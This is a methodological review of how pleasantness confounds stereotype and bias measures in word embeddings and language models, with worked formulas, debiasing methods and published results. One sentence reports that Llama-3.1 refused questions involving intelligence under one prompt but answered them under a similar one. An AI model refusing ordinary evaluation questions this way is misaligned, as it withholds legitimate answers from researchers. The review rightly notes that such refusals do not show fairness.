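The angles between the directions are more useful for judging the confound. Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. If two groups differed equally in valence and in the part of a test's direction orthogonal to valence, valence would make up about 9% of the score when the test's direction had a cosine of 0.1 with valence, and about 24% when the cosine was 0.3. So valence moderately confounds tests of typical traits, unless the groups differ much more in pleasantness than in the trait.

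Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlap affects a model's answers. They moved a word's input vector by 35% of its length along one scale, then tested the model's answers on another. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel" to describe winter. Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest Gemma model, which has a billion parameters, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. It was smaller but still clear in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

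People's ratings show the same overlap, so it isn't simply a fault of the models. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two scales' directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the same scales in the survey. When the researchers transformed the vectors to remove the correlations between them, the match between the models' scores and the human ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the valence that a stereotype test picks up is therefore part of what the trait words mean.

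### Gendered adjectives and pay gaps

A specific stereotype can be hard to tell from general unpleasantness, as an analysis of tweets shows. For *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained a separate word2vec embedding for each US state and Washington, D.C., using English tweets from 2018. They measured how strongly words were associated with female words rather than male ones, and compared this with the pay gap in each place.

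Words about threats, such as "dangerous" and "toxic", gave the strongest result. Differences in their gender lean accounted for 51% of the variance in the pay gap, which was wider where these words leaned more toward women. The researchers connect this to the idea that men assert dominance when something threatens their masculinity.

Valence could explain part of this result more simply. Words about victims, crime and low intelligence gave results in the same direction, accounting for 12% to 17% of the variance. The pay gap was narrower where words like "excellent" and "fantastic" leaned more toward women, which accounted for 21%. All of these results would follow if people in places with wider pay gaps generally wrote about women in less pleasant terms. But valence doesn't explain why threat words accounted for three times as much variance as the other unpleasant sets, so there may also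 be a specific association with threat.

Friedman and colleagues then looked at individual adjectives, using the norms from Warriner and colleagues. Adjectives that leaned more toward women in states with wider pay gaps had lower valence than adjectives that leaned more toward women in states with narrower gaps (p < 0.0000001). They also had lower dominance, which is correlated with valence and so hard to separate from it. All the adjectives come from the same 51 embeddings, so one difference between states could shift hundreds of them together, but the p-value treats each adjective as independent evidence.

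### Favourable attitudes and restrictive stereotypes

The confound can also hide a stereotype about a group that people like. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic (1994) described what psychologists now call the women-are-wonderful effect, in which people evaluate women more favourably than men overall. In *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, Koenig and colleagues (2011) explain that people regard women as the nicer and kinder sex. They also cite a survey of 705 women at vice-president level or above in large American companies, 72% of whom agreed that stereotypes about women's roles and abilities are a barrier to the highest positions.

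These findings are compatible because people can like a group without thinking its members have the traits a job requires. In *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, Eagly and Karau argue that people see a mismatch between what they expect of women and what they expect of leaders, which leads to two kinds of prejudice. People view women less favourably than men as potential leaders, and they judge the same leadership behaviour less favourably when it comes from a woman. A person can therefore have a positive attitude toward women in general and a negative one toward women who lead. A valence test that uses just women's names would measure only the first attitude.

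Even a strongly favourable attitude towards women does not indicate equality. In *Catching Up with Wonderful Women*, Krys and colleagues (2017) reanalysed data from 44 cultures and found that the tendency to view women more favourably than men is smaller in more gender-equal societies, where perceptions of men seem to improve more than perceptions of women. The comparison is correlational, but it is a reason not to treat a model's preference for women as evidence that the model is free of sexism.

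Several image models, as well as Sora, represent women as more pleasant than men. If such a model also links men with power, women's advantage in valence can cancel that stereotype in the test result, as in the example with a remainder of −0.03. In the same model, a test of warm against cold words would exaggerate the link between women and warmth. A researcher comparing the two results could wrongly conclude that the model has a strong stereotype about warmth and none about power.

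### Which tests does the objection reach?

An attitude test measures valence, so valence can't confound it. When the attributes are pleasant and unpleasant words, a lies close to v by design. The objection doesn't apply to the six attitude tests among the ten standard WEATs, though those tests may have other confounds.

Valence could confound the three gender tests, on careers, mathematics and science. In each, the words stereotypically associated with women are probably more pleasant, since "wedding" and "poetry" have warmer connotations than "salary" and "equations". If a model also represents women as more pleasant, valence pushes all three results toward the stereotype. Valence alone is unlikely to explain effects as large as the 1.81 for gender and careers, but estimating its share would require a test with words matched for valence.

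Valence is a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.90 between the gender scores of 50 occupations and the percentage of women working in them. It would explain the correlation only if the pleasantness of an occupation followed its share of women very closely, which doesn't seem to be the case. People rate "firefighter" as pleasant and "police officer" as unpleasant, but men hold most of the jobs in both. A stereotype result is harder to dismiss when it matches an outside measure that has little to do with valence.

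Broader sets of traits include some tests that are more vulnerable to confounding by valence than others. *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) uses 16 pairs of opposite traits based on the work of Koch and colleagues. Six pairs concern communion, which is close to warmth, and include dishonest–sincere, cold–warm and repellent–likable. The last is effectively an attitude test. Six more concern agency, such as powerless–powerful and poor–wealthy. One end of these pairs is usually more pleasant, but the traits also have meaning apart from valence.

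The four pairs about beliefs, including traditional–modern and conservative–liberal, are the least exposed to confounding by valence, because neither end is pleasant to everyone. But the confound depends on the difference in valence between the two ends in the model. If a model learned mostly from text by people who dislike conservatives, "conservative" will be the unpleasant end, and any group the model represents as unpleasant will score as somewhat more conservative.

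## Can valence be removed from a bias measure or held constant?

A researcher who suspects that valence explains a stereotype result can correct the measurement or alter the model, sometimes with the same formula. A correction changes the calculation but not the vectors, and it works if the score then measures the intended trait, such as leadership, rather than general pleasantness. An alteration changes the vectors themselves, which other software may use to rank search results or filter comments, so it works only if those systems treat groups more equally.

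### Word lists with equal pleasantness

The simplest correction is to choose two sets of trait words that are equally pleasant on average, as Rudman and colleagues did for the IAT. The researcher looks up each word in a set of valence norms and drops words until the two sets have the same average rating. If three power words have ratings of 8, 6 and 4 and three weakness words have ratings of 6, 4 and 2, dropping the 8 and the 2 brings both averages to 5.

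Equal human ratings don't guarantee equal valence in the embedding. When the ValNorm score is 0.87, a typical word's valence in the embedding differs from the value its human rating predicts by about half a standard deviation, since √(1 − 0.87²) is 0.49. For two lists of eight words with identical average ratings, the typical gap between their average valences in the embedding is then 0.49 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers can measure this gap and swap words until it is close to zero.

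Some traits have too few suitable words. A list of warm words no more pleasant than the cold words would hardly be about warmth.

A related precaution is to balance positive and negative traits within a single list. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* describes a procedure for finding the traits that embeddings link to groups defined by gender, ethnicity and class together. One version uses the 100 most positive and 100 most negative traits from a standard list. The main conclusions held when the researchers changed the number of traits or used nouns or verbs instead. Balancing prevents a group from being linked to more positive traits just because the list contains more of them, but the traits still differ in pleasantness.

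### Valence as a covariate

With several hundred words instead of two short lists, a researcher can hold valence constant statistically. For each word, one calculates a group gap g, such as its average cosine with women's names minus its average cosine with men's names. One then fits a regression over the words:

g = b₀ + b₁ × trait rating + b₂ × valence rating + error

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much the gap changes with the trait among equally pleasant words. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1,

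b₁ = [r(g, trait) − r(g, valence) × r(trait, valence)] / [1 − r(trait, valence)²]

Suppose the gap correlates at 0.40 with ratings of power and at 0.50 with valence, and power and valence correlate at 0.60. Then b₁ is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.64, or about 0.16, so most of the 0.40 correlation came from valence.

Correlated ratings make the estimate less precise. In the adjective analysis by Friedman and colleagues, valence and dominance moved together for the pay gap and for women's share of the workforce, of state legislators and of mathematics and computer science degrees. A regression with both ratings might have separated them. Dodds and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between valence and dominance, which would make the standard errors only about 15% larger than if the ratings were uncorrelated, while a correlation of 0.9 would more than double them.

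A more serious problem is that human ratings measure the embedding's valence imperfectly, so controlling for them removes only part of its influence. Suppose that power has no effect of its own, and that the embedding's valence correlates at 0.50 with the group gap and at 0.60 with power. Valence alone then produces a correlation of 0.30 between power and the gap. If the human ratings correlate at 0.87 with the embedding's valence, controlling for them leaves b₁ at about 0.10. This is a third of the false result, and it would be statistically significant with enough words.

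Some studies use a similar regression to measure valence bias instead of controlling for it. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) relates the strength of each word's association with a social category to the word's rating in the NRC VAD lexicon. The study uses this method for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and measures stereotypes with a separate method that uses chosen target words. Adding a trait rating to the regression would measure stereotypes with valence held constant.

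### Subtracting the valence component

If v is a valence direction of length 1, one can remove a word's valence component with

w′ = w − (w · v) v

For example, if v is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w′ is (0, 0.8). One can treat the test direction a, the difference between the average vectors of the two attribute sets, in the same way:

a′ = a − (a · v) v

It makes no difference to the dot-product score which of the two a researcher changes:

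w′ · a = w · a − (w · v)(v · a)

w · a′ = w · a − (a · v)(w · v)

Both equal the remainder from the decomposition in the previous section. Changing both vectors gives the same result, because nothing is left to subtract the second time.

The equality breaks down if the researcher rescales the vectors to length 1 afterwards, as cosine similarity does automatically. Rescaling a′ multiplies every target's score by the same number, so the effect size d stays the same. But w′ has length √(1 − (w · v)²), which differs from word to word. Take two names with the same remainder of 0.020, one with a valence of 0.1 and the other with a valence of 0.6. After rescaling, their scores are 0.0201 and 0.025. The second is now about 24% higher only because that name was more strongly valenced, so valence has re-entered the score it was supposed to leave. It is safer to subtract valence from the test direction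 and keep the targets as they are. (Rescaling each attribute word before averaging can also turn the test direction itself.)

The result depends on how accurately v is estimated. If the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, and the error is unrelated to the groups and the trait, a fraction 1 − c² of the valence term remains, which is 19% when c is 0.9 and 51% when c is 0.7.

### Identical sentences

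With language models, a researcher can also control for valence by putting different groups into the same sentence and comparing the scores, so that the sentiment of the sentence cancels out. Suppose that "The Danish man lost his keys" has a valence score of −0.30 and "The Turkish man lost his keys" has −0.34. If both men win a prize instead, the scores are 0.40 and 0.36. The gap between the groups is 0.04 both times, even though the second pair of sentences is much more pleasant. Zhang and colleagues compare groups this way because a text can have strong sentiment without being biased.

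The cancellation is exact only if the sentence shifts both groups equally. If the gap were 0.04 in one sentence and 0.01 in the other, the researcher would need many sentences and should report how much the gap varies.

Using identical sentences for every group removes differences in the valence of the context, but not in the valence of the groups themselves. An attitude test needs those differences to remain because it measures them. In a leadership test, however, they are a confound, because a group that the model represents as more pleasant still gains an advantage from the pleasantness of the leadership words.

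The group labels can also add valence. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues wanted the two words in each pair to be about equally common. Because "uneducated" is roughly ten times rarer in books than "educated", they used "ignorant" instead. This improved the match in frequency, but it also meant they were partly comparing a compliment with an insult.

### Separate scores for valence and traits

A researcher can also leave valence in the data and report it alongside the traits. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for the words that language models produce about groups. Its dictionaries assign more than 15,700 terms to over 14 dimensions of stereotypes. "Amicable" and "unfriendly" are both coded 1 for sociability because both concern it. A separate code records direction, which here is whether the word means high or low sociability, and another score gives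 each word's valence from −1 to 1.

If half of a model's words for a group are "amicable" and half are "unfriendly", the average valence may be near zero, but the sociability score shows that the model mostly describes the group by how friendly it is. A valence score alone could not distinguish this group from one the model describes in neutral words. According to *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, most research on stereotypes in language models has measured general valence, partly because this is easy to do.

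Separate scores can still depend on each other. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* ranked 414 traits by their cosine similarity to a group in each decade and kept the top ten. It then calculated the group's valence from the valence of those ten traits in that decade. If "untrustworthy" enters the top ten, the group's stereotype and its valence change together by construction. A correlation between the two would therefore be weak evidence that one causes the other.

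### Removing a direction from a model

The best-known alteration of an embedding is meant to remove gender. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for removing it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", while keeping it in gender-specific words, such as "queen" and "brother". The method finds a gender direction from ten pairs like "she" and "he", then subtracts each neutral word's component along it, using the same formula as above. It also adjusts the pairs so that "nurse" ends up equally close to "she" and "he".

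Bolukbasi and his co-authors recognized that gender could also link two neutral words, which they called indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of this association to gender.

An equivalent method for valence would remove the valence component from the names of groups but keep it in words like "rainbow" and "vomit". Removing it from every word would leave the embedding unable to represent pleasantness, and its ValNorm score would fall sharply.

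Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, supplied a way to measure whether group words differ in sentiment. They trained a classifier to distinguish positive from negative words by their vectors, then used it to estimate the probability that each of a set of identity words, such as nationalities, is negative. Dividing each probability by the total gives shares p₁ to pₜ for t groups. The Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) measures how far these shares are from equal:

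RNSB = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ × t)

The RNSB is zero when all groups have equal probabilities. If two groups have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the RNSB is about 0.13 with natural logarithms.

| Identity words | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Sweeney and Najafian describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than the other two's, but for religion it is only about 3.5 times lower than word2vec's. The comparison is still encouraging because ConceptNet also did well on ValNorm.

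The RNSB uses only each term's share of the total negative-sentiment probability, so it doesn't measure how negative the terms are overall. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same result as 0.3 and 0.1, and an embedding that represents all nationalities as equally negative gets a perfect score of zero, even if they are all very negative.

In *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning* (2020), the same researchers used adversarial learning to reduce the bias. In this kind of training, one part of a system is trained to predict a property from the vectors, while another part adjusts the vectors to make the prediction fail. Nakeshimana explains in *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP* that the aim is to move words like "Mexican" and "German" to a neutral point between positive and negative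 sentiment without distorting the rest of their meaning.

Sweeney and Najafian also tested the altered vectors in a classifier for toxic comments, using sentences that differed only in the identity word. Nakeshimana reports better results with the altered vectors, and Sweeney (2019), in *Understanding and mitigating unintended demographic bias in machine learning systems*, reports "substantial improvements in fairness" from a wider set of techniques. Testing a complete system is more informative than measuring sentiment again, because a method trained to lower a measure will usually lower it.

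### What a model keeps after removal

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined what was left in embeddings after two methods had removed gender from them. One method was from Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in the last number, which users can then discard.

They ran three checks on words that had leaned strongly toward one gender in the original embedding. First, they clustered 1,000 of these words into two groups without using their gender lean. Second, they trained a classifier on another 1,000 words to predict the gender lean of 4,000 more. Third, for professions, they correlated the original gender lean with the number of male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first two checks.

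| Check | Bolukbasi method: before | After | GN-GloVe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The algebra explains why so much survives. Subtracting a direction v from two words changes their dot product only a little:

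w₁′ · w₂′ = w₁ · w₂ − (w₁ · v)(w₂ · v)

If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a dot product of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.2, subtracting that component lowers the dot product to 0.46. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Similarly, subtracting valence from a group's name would barely move it away from words like "gang" or "slum".

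The checks used the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so the percentages would probably be lower for typical words. The checks also don't show that a system would use the remaining information. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a hiring classifier trained on biased résumés could learn from that information, which is plausible but needs a separate test.

Adversarial training has a similar problem. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers to hide writers' demographic attributes. The adversary did no better than chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards still recovered the attributes at well above chance. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, found that this new classifier did poorly on fresh samples and on other kinds of text,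 apparently because it had relied on patterns specific to the original data. Recoverable information is therefore most worrying when the classifier that recovers it also works on new data.

Later methods aim to remove everything that a linear classifier could use. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed training a classifier, removing its direction, training another on what remains, and repeating until no classifier succeeds. For a rating such as valence, one subtraction can be enough with the right direction. Let y be the human rating of each word, and let c be the covariance vector, which lists how each number in the word vectors varies with y. If u is c divided by its length, subtracting the component along u changes the covariance to

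c − (c · u) u = 0

A linear regression can then predict the ratings no better than their average does. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a method that meets this condition while changing the vectors as little as possible.

The guarantee covers only linear methods and the words used to calculate c. Gonen and Goldberg used a nonlinear classifier, and Choi and Weber found partly nonlinear structure in language models' representations of emotion.

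More recent work on language models suggests that changing valence has side effects. Kozlowski and colleagues found that making directions independent reduces the match with human ratings, so removing valence completely would probably also damage a model's representation of traits like kindness.

The self-reflection instructions that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced differences in valence without anyone editing the vectors. The reduction largely persisted when the researchers disabled weights in groups of neighbouring layers, so it did not depend on one small part of the network. However, Llama-3.1 refused to answer questions involving intelligence when given one of the instructions, but answered them when given another with a similar meaning. A refusal to discuss a group does not show that the model treats it fairly, which is another reason to check a model's behaviour as well as its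 valence scores.

### When control removes the stereotype itself

Suppose that an embedding links a group to crime, and the group also scores as unpleasant. Whether a researcher should control for valence depends on why the score is low. There are two simple possibilities:

- **General hostility:** hostile writing → low valence → higher crime score
- **Specific stereotype:** writing about the group and crime → higher crime score, and also → low valence

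Removing valence is right in the first case, where it is a confound. In the second case, valence is a consequence of the stereotype, so removing it also removes part of what the researcher wants to measure, which statisticians call over-control.

Subtracting valence can remove part of a genuine stereotype. Suppose the crime direction a has length 1 and a · v is −0.5, because crime words are unpleasant. If hostile writing only moves a group 0.2 toward unpleasantness, the group's crime score rises by 0.10, and subtracting valence correctly removes that increase. But if writing about crime moves the group 0.2 along the crime direction, its crime score rises by 0.20 and its valence falls by 0.10. Subtracting valence then reduces the score to 0.15, a loss of 25%. If a · v were −0.8, the loss would be 64%.

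When both influences are present, the raw score is 0.30, the adjusted score is 0.15, and the true value is 0.20. Reporting both scores would therefore bracket the true value for a disliked group, but not for a group that people like. If warm writing instead moves the group 0.2 toward pleasantness, the raw score is 0.10 and the adjusted score is still 0.15, both below the true value.

The usual seed words make over-control worse in tests about crime. The unpleasant list includes "murder", "assault", "jail" and "prison", so the valence direction is partly a crime direction. The unpleasant list also includes "poverty", and the pleasant list includes "diploma" and "honest", which creates similar problems for tests of class, education and morality. Researchers can reduce the overlap by leaving out seed words related to the trait being tested and using words like "rainbow" and "vomit" instead.

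Controlling for valence can even create a relationship that wasn't there. Suppose that links to crime and links to poverty both make groups unpleasant but are otherwise unrelated:

link to crime → low valence ← link to poverty

Among groups with equally low valence, those with weaker links to crime will tend to have stronger links to poverty, because something else must explain their low scores. A regression that controls for valence would then make the two stereotypes appear to exclude each other.

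Whether to control for valence also depends on the research question. Some control is necessary to test whether an embedding links a group to crime beyond a general association with unpleasantness. But if the question is whether a system that uses the embedding might treat the group as criminal, the raw association matters, whatever produced it.

The vectors alone usually can't show whether hostility toward a group or the group's link to crime came first. Articles about crime put the group's name near words like "grief" and "fear", which lowers its valence in much the same way as hostile writing does. Changing the training text would provide better evidence. A researcher could train three embeddings: one on the full text, one without the passages that mention the group together with crime, and, as a control, one without the same number of other passages about the group. If the group's valence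 rose only in the second embedding, its low score would be at least partly a result of the stereotype.

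## What besides hostility can make a group score as unpleasant?

A low valence score means that a group's name or label is close to unpleasant words in the embedding. Hostile writing can cause this, but so can sympathetic news reports, a rare name or a poorly chosen seed word. In image embeddings, a frown can lower a photograph's score. These other causes can affect even attitude tests, where valence itself is not a confound.

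### Bad or badly off

Suppose a newspaper reports that a man driven by hatred assaulted a transgender woman, and that her friends are in grief. "Transgender" then occurs near "hatred", "assault" and "grief", all on the unpleasant list. The report condemns the attacker, but the training method uses only which words occur together. Articles about poverty, illness or discrimination have the same effect on any group they describe, even when the writer sympathizes with the group.

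The usual seed words make this more likely. Of the 25 unpleasant words, 11 name misfortunes, such as "sickness", "poverty" and "tragedy". Another eight, including "murder", "abuse" and "prison", concern violence, hatred or punishment, and most of them can describe what happens to victims as easily as what attackers do. The other six are words like "filth" and "ugly". None of the 25 is as clear a condemnation of a person's character as "evil" or "cruel".

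If a group's cosine with each of the 11 misfortune words rises by 0.05 and nothing else changes, its average cosine with all 25 unpleasant words rises by 0.022 (0.05 × 11/25), and its association score falls by the same amount. Insults that raised its cosine with each of 11 other unpleasant words on the list by 0.05 would lower the score equally.

In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, Hauser and Schwarz (2022) include "ease" among verbs that people rate as roughly neutral but that mostly occur with unpleasant words. "Ease" means to relieve, so it regularly appears next to words for things that need relieving. A group that often receives help or protection could end up near unpleasant words for the same reason.

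Researchers could test this explanation by scoring each group twice, once with misfortune words and once with words of condemnation such as "evil" and "vile". If the group is represented as badly off rather than bad, the first score should be much lower than the second. The two scores won't be fully independent, because both kinds of words are unpleasant and so partly share a direction. Scores for "orphans" and "hostages" would be a useful baseline, since people pity them and rarely blame them.

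The explanation probably fits group labels better than first names, because reports about discrimination usually mention the group, while everyday mentions of someone called Latoya aren't about discrimination. A low score can still do harm, whatever its cause, because software that rates the sentiment of sentences may rate a sentence as more negative for mentioning the group.

### Rare names

The best-known evidence on word frequency comes from van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and trained one word2vec model on equal samples from all the areas. They then continued training a separate copy of the model on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran a WEAT on each copy, using the names and seed words from 2017, and compared the results with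 other measures of racial attitudes and segregation in the same area.

The table gives standardized regression coefficients. Those in the first column are ordinary correlations. The standard controls include poverty, education and population density. Asterisks mark coefficients significant at the 5% level.

| Measure in the same area | No controls | Standard controls | Relative frequency of Black names |
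|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

In the first column, areas whose WEAT scores were more anti-Black had more implicit and explicit bias, but less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. This pattern makes more sense if the WEAT mostly measured how rare Black names were in the tweets, which depends heavily on how many Black people live in the area, than if it measured hostility. When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the relative frequency of the names, none of the five coefficients remained significant.

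That doesn't mean all five associations are zero. With 214 areas, a simple correlation has to be at least about 0.13 to be significant, and the coefficient for segregation is the same in the last two columns. The share of Black residents could also influence both how people write and what they think, in which case controlling for name frequency would remove some real differences in attitude. A regression can't settle this, but an experiment that changes only a word's frequency can show whether frequency alone distorts a score.

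Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, ran such an experiment on Wikipedia. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion doesn't change which words typically appear near "he", so a good measure of gender bias should hardly change. In GloVe, however, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess". Common words had shifted toward the more common pronoun, and rare words toward the rarer one. They found similar distortions when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

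They also trained embeddings on a copy of Wikipedia with all its words in random order. All pairs of words should then be about equally similar, but similarity still depended on word frequency in GloVe, fastText and the skip-gram version of word2vec. The training methods themselves must therefore cause this dependence. The details may differ for the tweets experiment, which used CBOW, a different version of word2vec.

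### Are pleasant words more common?

If embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, a rare name will score as unpleasant only when the unpleasant seed words are rarer than the pleasant ones. Van Loon and colleagues suggest they are, because people use positive words more often. Two groups of researchers disagree about how general this pattern is.

In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) combined valence norms in English, German and Spanish with word counts from the web. Positive words tended to be more common, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.40 between valence and the logarithm of frequency across the full lists. The relationship is loose. For example, "party" and "sunrise" have the same valence rating, but "party" is about 21 times as common.

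Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected 50 ratings for each of about 10,000 common words in each of ten languages. They also found more positive words than negative ones, but the balance was nearly the same at every frequency. The average rating typically fell by only 0.1 on a nine-point scale for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking.

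Each side objects to the other's materials. Garcia and colleagues argue that an earlier English study from Dodds's group used poorly controlled online raters, who may have leaned toward positive answers. Dodds and colleagues reject word lists chosen by experts because they don't match the frequencies of ordinary language. A positive lean among raters could explain why so many words scored above neutral, but it would raise common and rare words alike, so it wouldn't hide a trend across word frequency. The disagreement more likely arises because Dodds and colleagues rated only the most common words, which leaves out many of the rare ones.

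A bias test uses at most 50 seed words, and researchers can count how often those appear in the training text, so the test doesn't depend on who is right about language as a whole.

### Names in language models

Results from language models are more mixed. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in four models. In the Wikipedia text they used, the median White man's name occurred 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. They then correlated frequency with pleasantness for the names common among Asian, Black and Hispanic people. A positive number in the table means that rarer names tended to be less pleasant.

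| Seed words per side | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Only one of the eight correlations is large, and it disappears in the same model with the shorter seed lists. Measuring at the wrong layer probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because Wolfe and Caliskan used the layer with the best ValNorm score in each model, and all of these scores were above 0.85. Rarity can therefore correlate with unpleasantness in a language model, but not reliably.

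Wolfe and Caliskan also concluded that the models overfit rare names, meaning that they represent these names too rigidly, based on the few contexts in which the names appeared in training. Part of the evidence for this no longer holds. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022), Wolfe reports that the correlations with frequency were no longer significant after a coding error in the comparison between layers was corrected. The error did not affect the pleasantness results.

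Newer models are still sensitive to word frequency in other tasks. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models judged more accurately whether one statement follows from another when the word frequencies fitted the pattern the models had learned. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), models answered questions best when the names and other terms in question were of medium frequency, and did worse when they were very rare or very common. Neither result concerns valence, but the second is a reason not to assume that the effect of frequency is always linear.

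### Labels with meanings of their own

Some labels in the 2023 study by Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues, such as "destitute", "stupid" and "ignorant", are unpleasant by definition. The effect for affluent and destitute people therefore doesn't show how the models represent poor people in general. A comparison of "rich" with "working-class" would be closer to a test of attitudes.

Other labels have several senses. "Short" also means brief or lacking, "fat" is an ingredient, and "black" is a colour. A static embedding merges these senses into one vector, while a contextual model can partly separate them when the next word is "person". Valentini and colleagues chose "african" and "european" for their experiment because these are less ambiguous than "black" and "white".

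First names avoid this problem but can carry a famous person's reputation. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that language models continued sentences about someone called Donald very differently from sentences about people with other names, because the models linked the name to Donald Trump. To avoid this, Wolfe and Caliskan removed sentences in which a first name belonged to a public figure.

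Some pairs of labels also differ greatly in frequency, despite the attempt to match them. In English books, "transgender" is about 20 times as common as "cisgender", and "Christian" about 14 times as common as "Muslim". "Transgender" scored lower than "cisgender" in all five models, the opposite of what we'd expect if common labels scored as more pleasant. "Muslim" scored slightly higher than "Christian" on average. Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the frequency ratio and the average effect size is about −0.53, so the rarer label tended to score as more pleasant, but the correlation isn't significant with so few pairs. The tweets result therefore doesn't explain the bias against transgender people in these models.

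The rarity of "cisgender" could also affect its score because most writers mention that someone is cisgender only when gender identity is the topic. The word therefore probably appears mainly in academic or sympathetic texts, while "transgender" also appears in crime reports and political arguments. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why GPT-Neo represents a "white" person as slightly less pleasant than a "black" one (d = −0.12). English writers often leave "white" unsaid, so the word tends to appear where race is already an issue. In both cases, the score partly reflects the kind of text in which writers use the label.

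### Seed words with social content

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on bias and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier bias research. To see how much the choice of list matters, they trained embeddings on book reviews and compared six published lists of words for women with the average vector of the unpleasant seed words. One list had words like "woman" and "she", another had "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and a third had occupations such as "nanny". All six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. Which genre appears to portray women more negatively could therefore depend on the list. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduced most of the paper's results.

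That experiment varied the words for the group and kept the unpleasant words the same. The seed words matter too. In BERT, the correlation for rare names fell from 0.49 to −0.02 when only the seed words changed.

Some seed words are also directly linked to particular groups. "Heaven", "paradise" and "miracle" are on the pleasant list, so a comparison of Christians with atheists would partly measure who appears in religious writing. "Diamond", "vacation" and "diploma" favour people with money and education. "Divorce", which can be a relief, is on the unpleasant list and will lower the score of any group that often appears in articles about marriage. Antoniak and Mimno give the example of "cancer", which may occur more often with some groups for medical reasons.

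One word in a list of 25 has a weight of 4%. If two groups differ by 0.25 in their cosine with "heaven" and are equal on every other seed word, their association scores differ by only 0.01. With lists of eight, the difference is about 0.03. Longer lists reduce the effect of one bad word, but they don't help when several words share the same slant, as the religious words do.

### Good and bad in similar company

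A more basic difficulty is that opposites appear in similar contexts. "The food was good" and "the food was bad" differ in one word, and both adjectives occur with "very", "news" and "weather". Under the distributional hypothesis, "good" and "bad" should therefore have similar vectors.

The association score is the difference between two similarities, so it can be small even when both are large. If a name has a cosine of 0.50 with "good" and 0.48 with "bad", its score is 0.02, and an error of 0.03 in either cosine could reverse the sign. The valence direction is the difference between the unit vectors of the two seed words. If those vectors have a cosine of 0.8, their difference has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles, so the same amount of noise can shift the valence direction more than twice as much.

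In a related result, Antoniak and Mimno found that the more similar two artificial word lists were, the less of the variation between them a single direction could capture (r = −0.67). They saw similar trends with WEAT.

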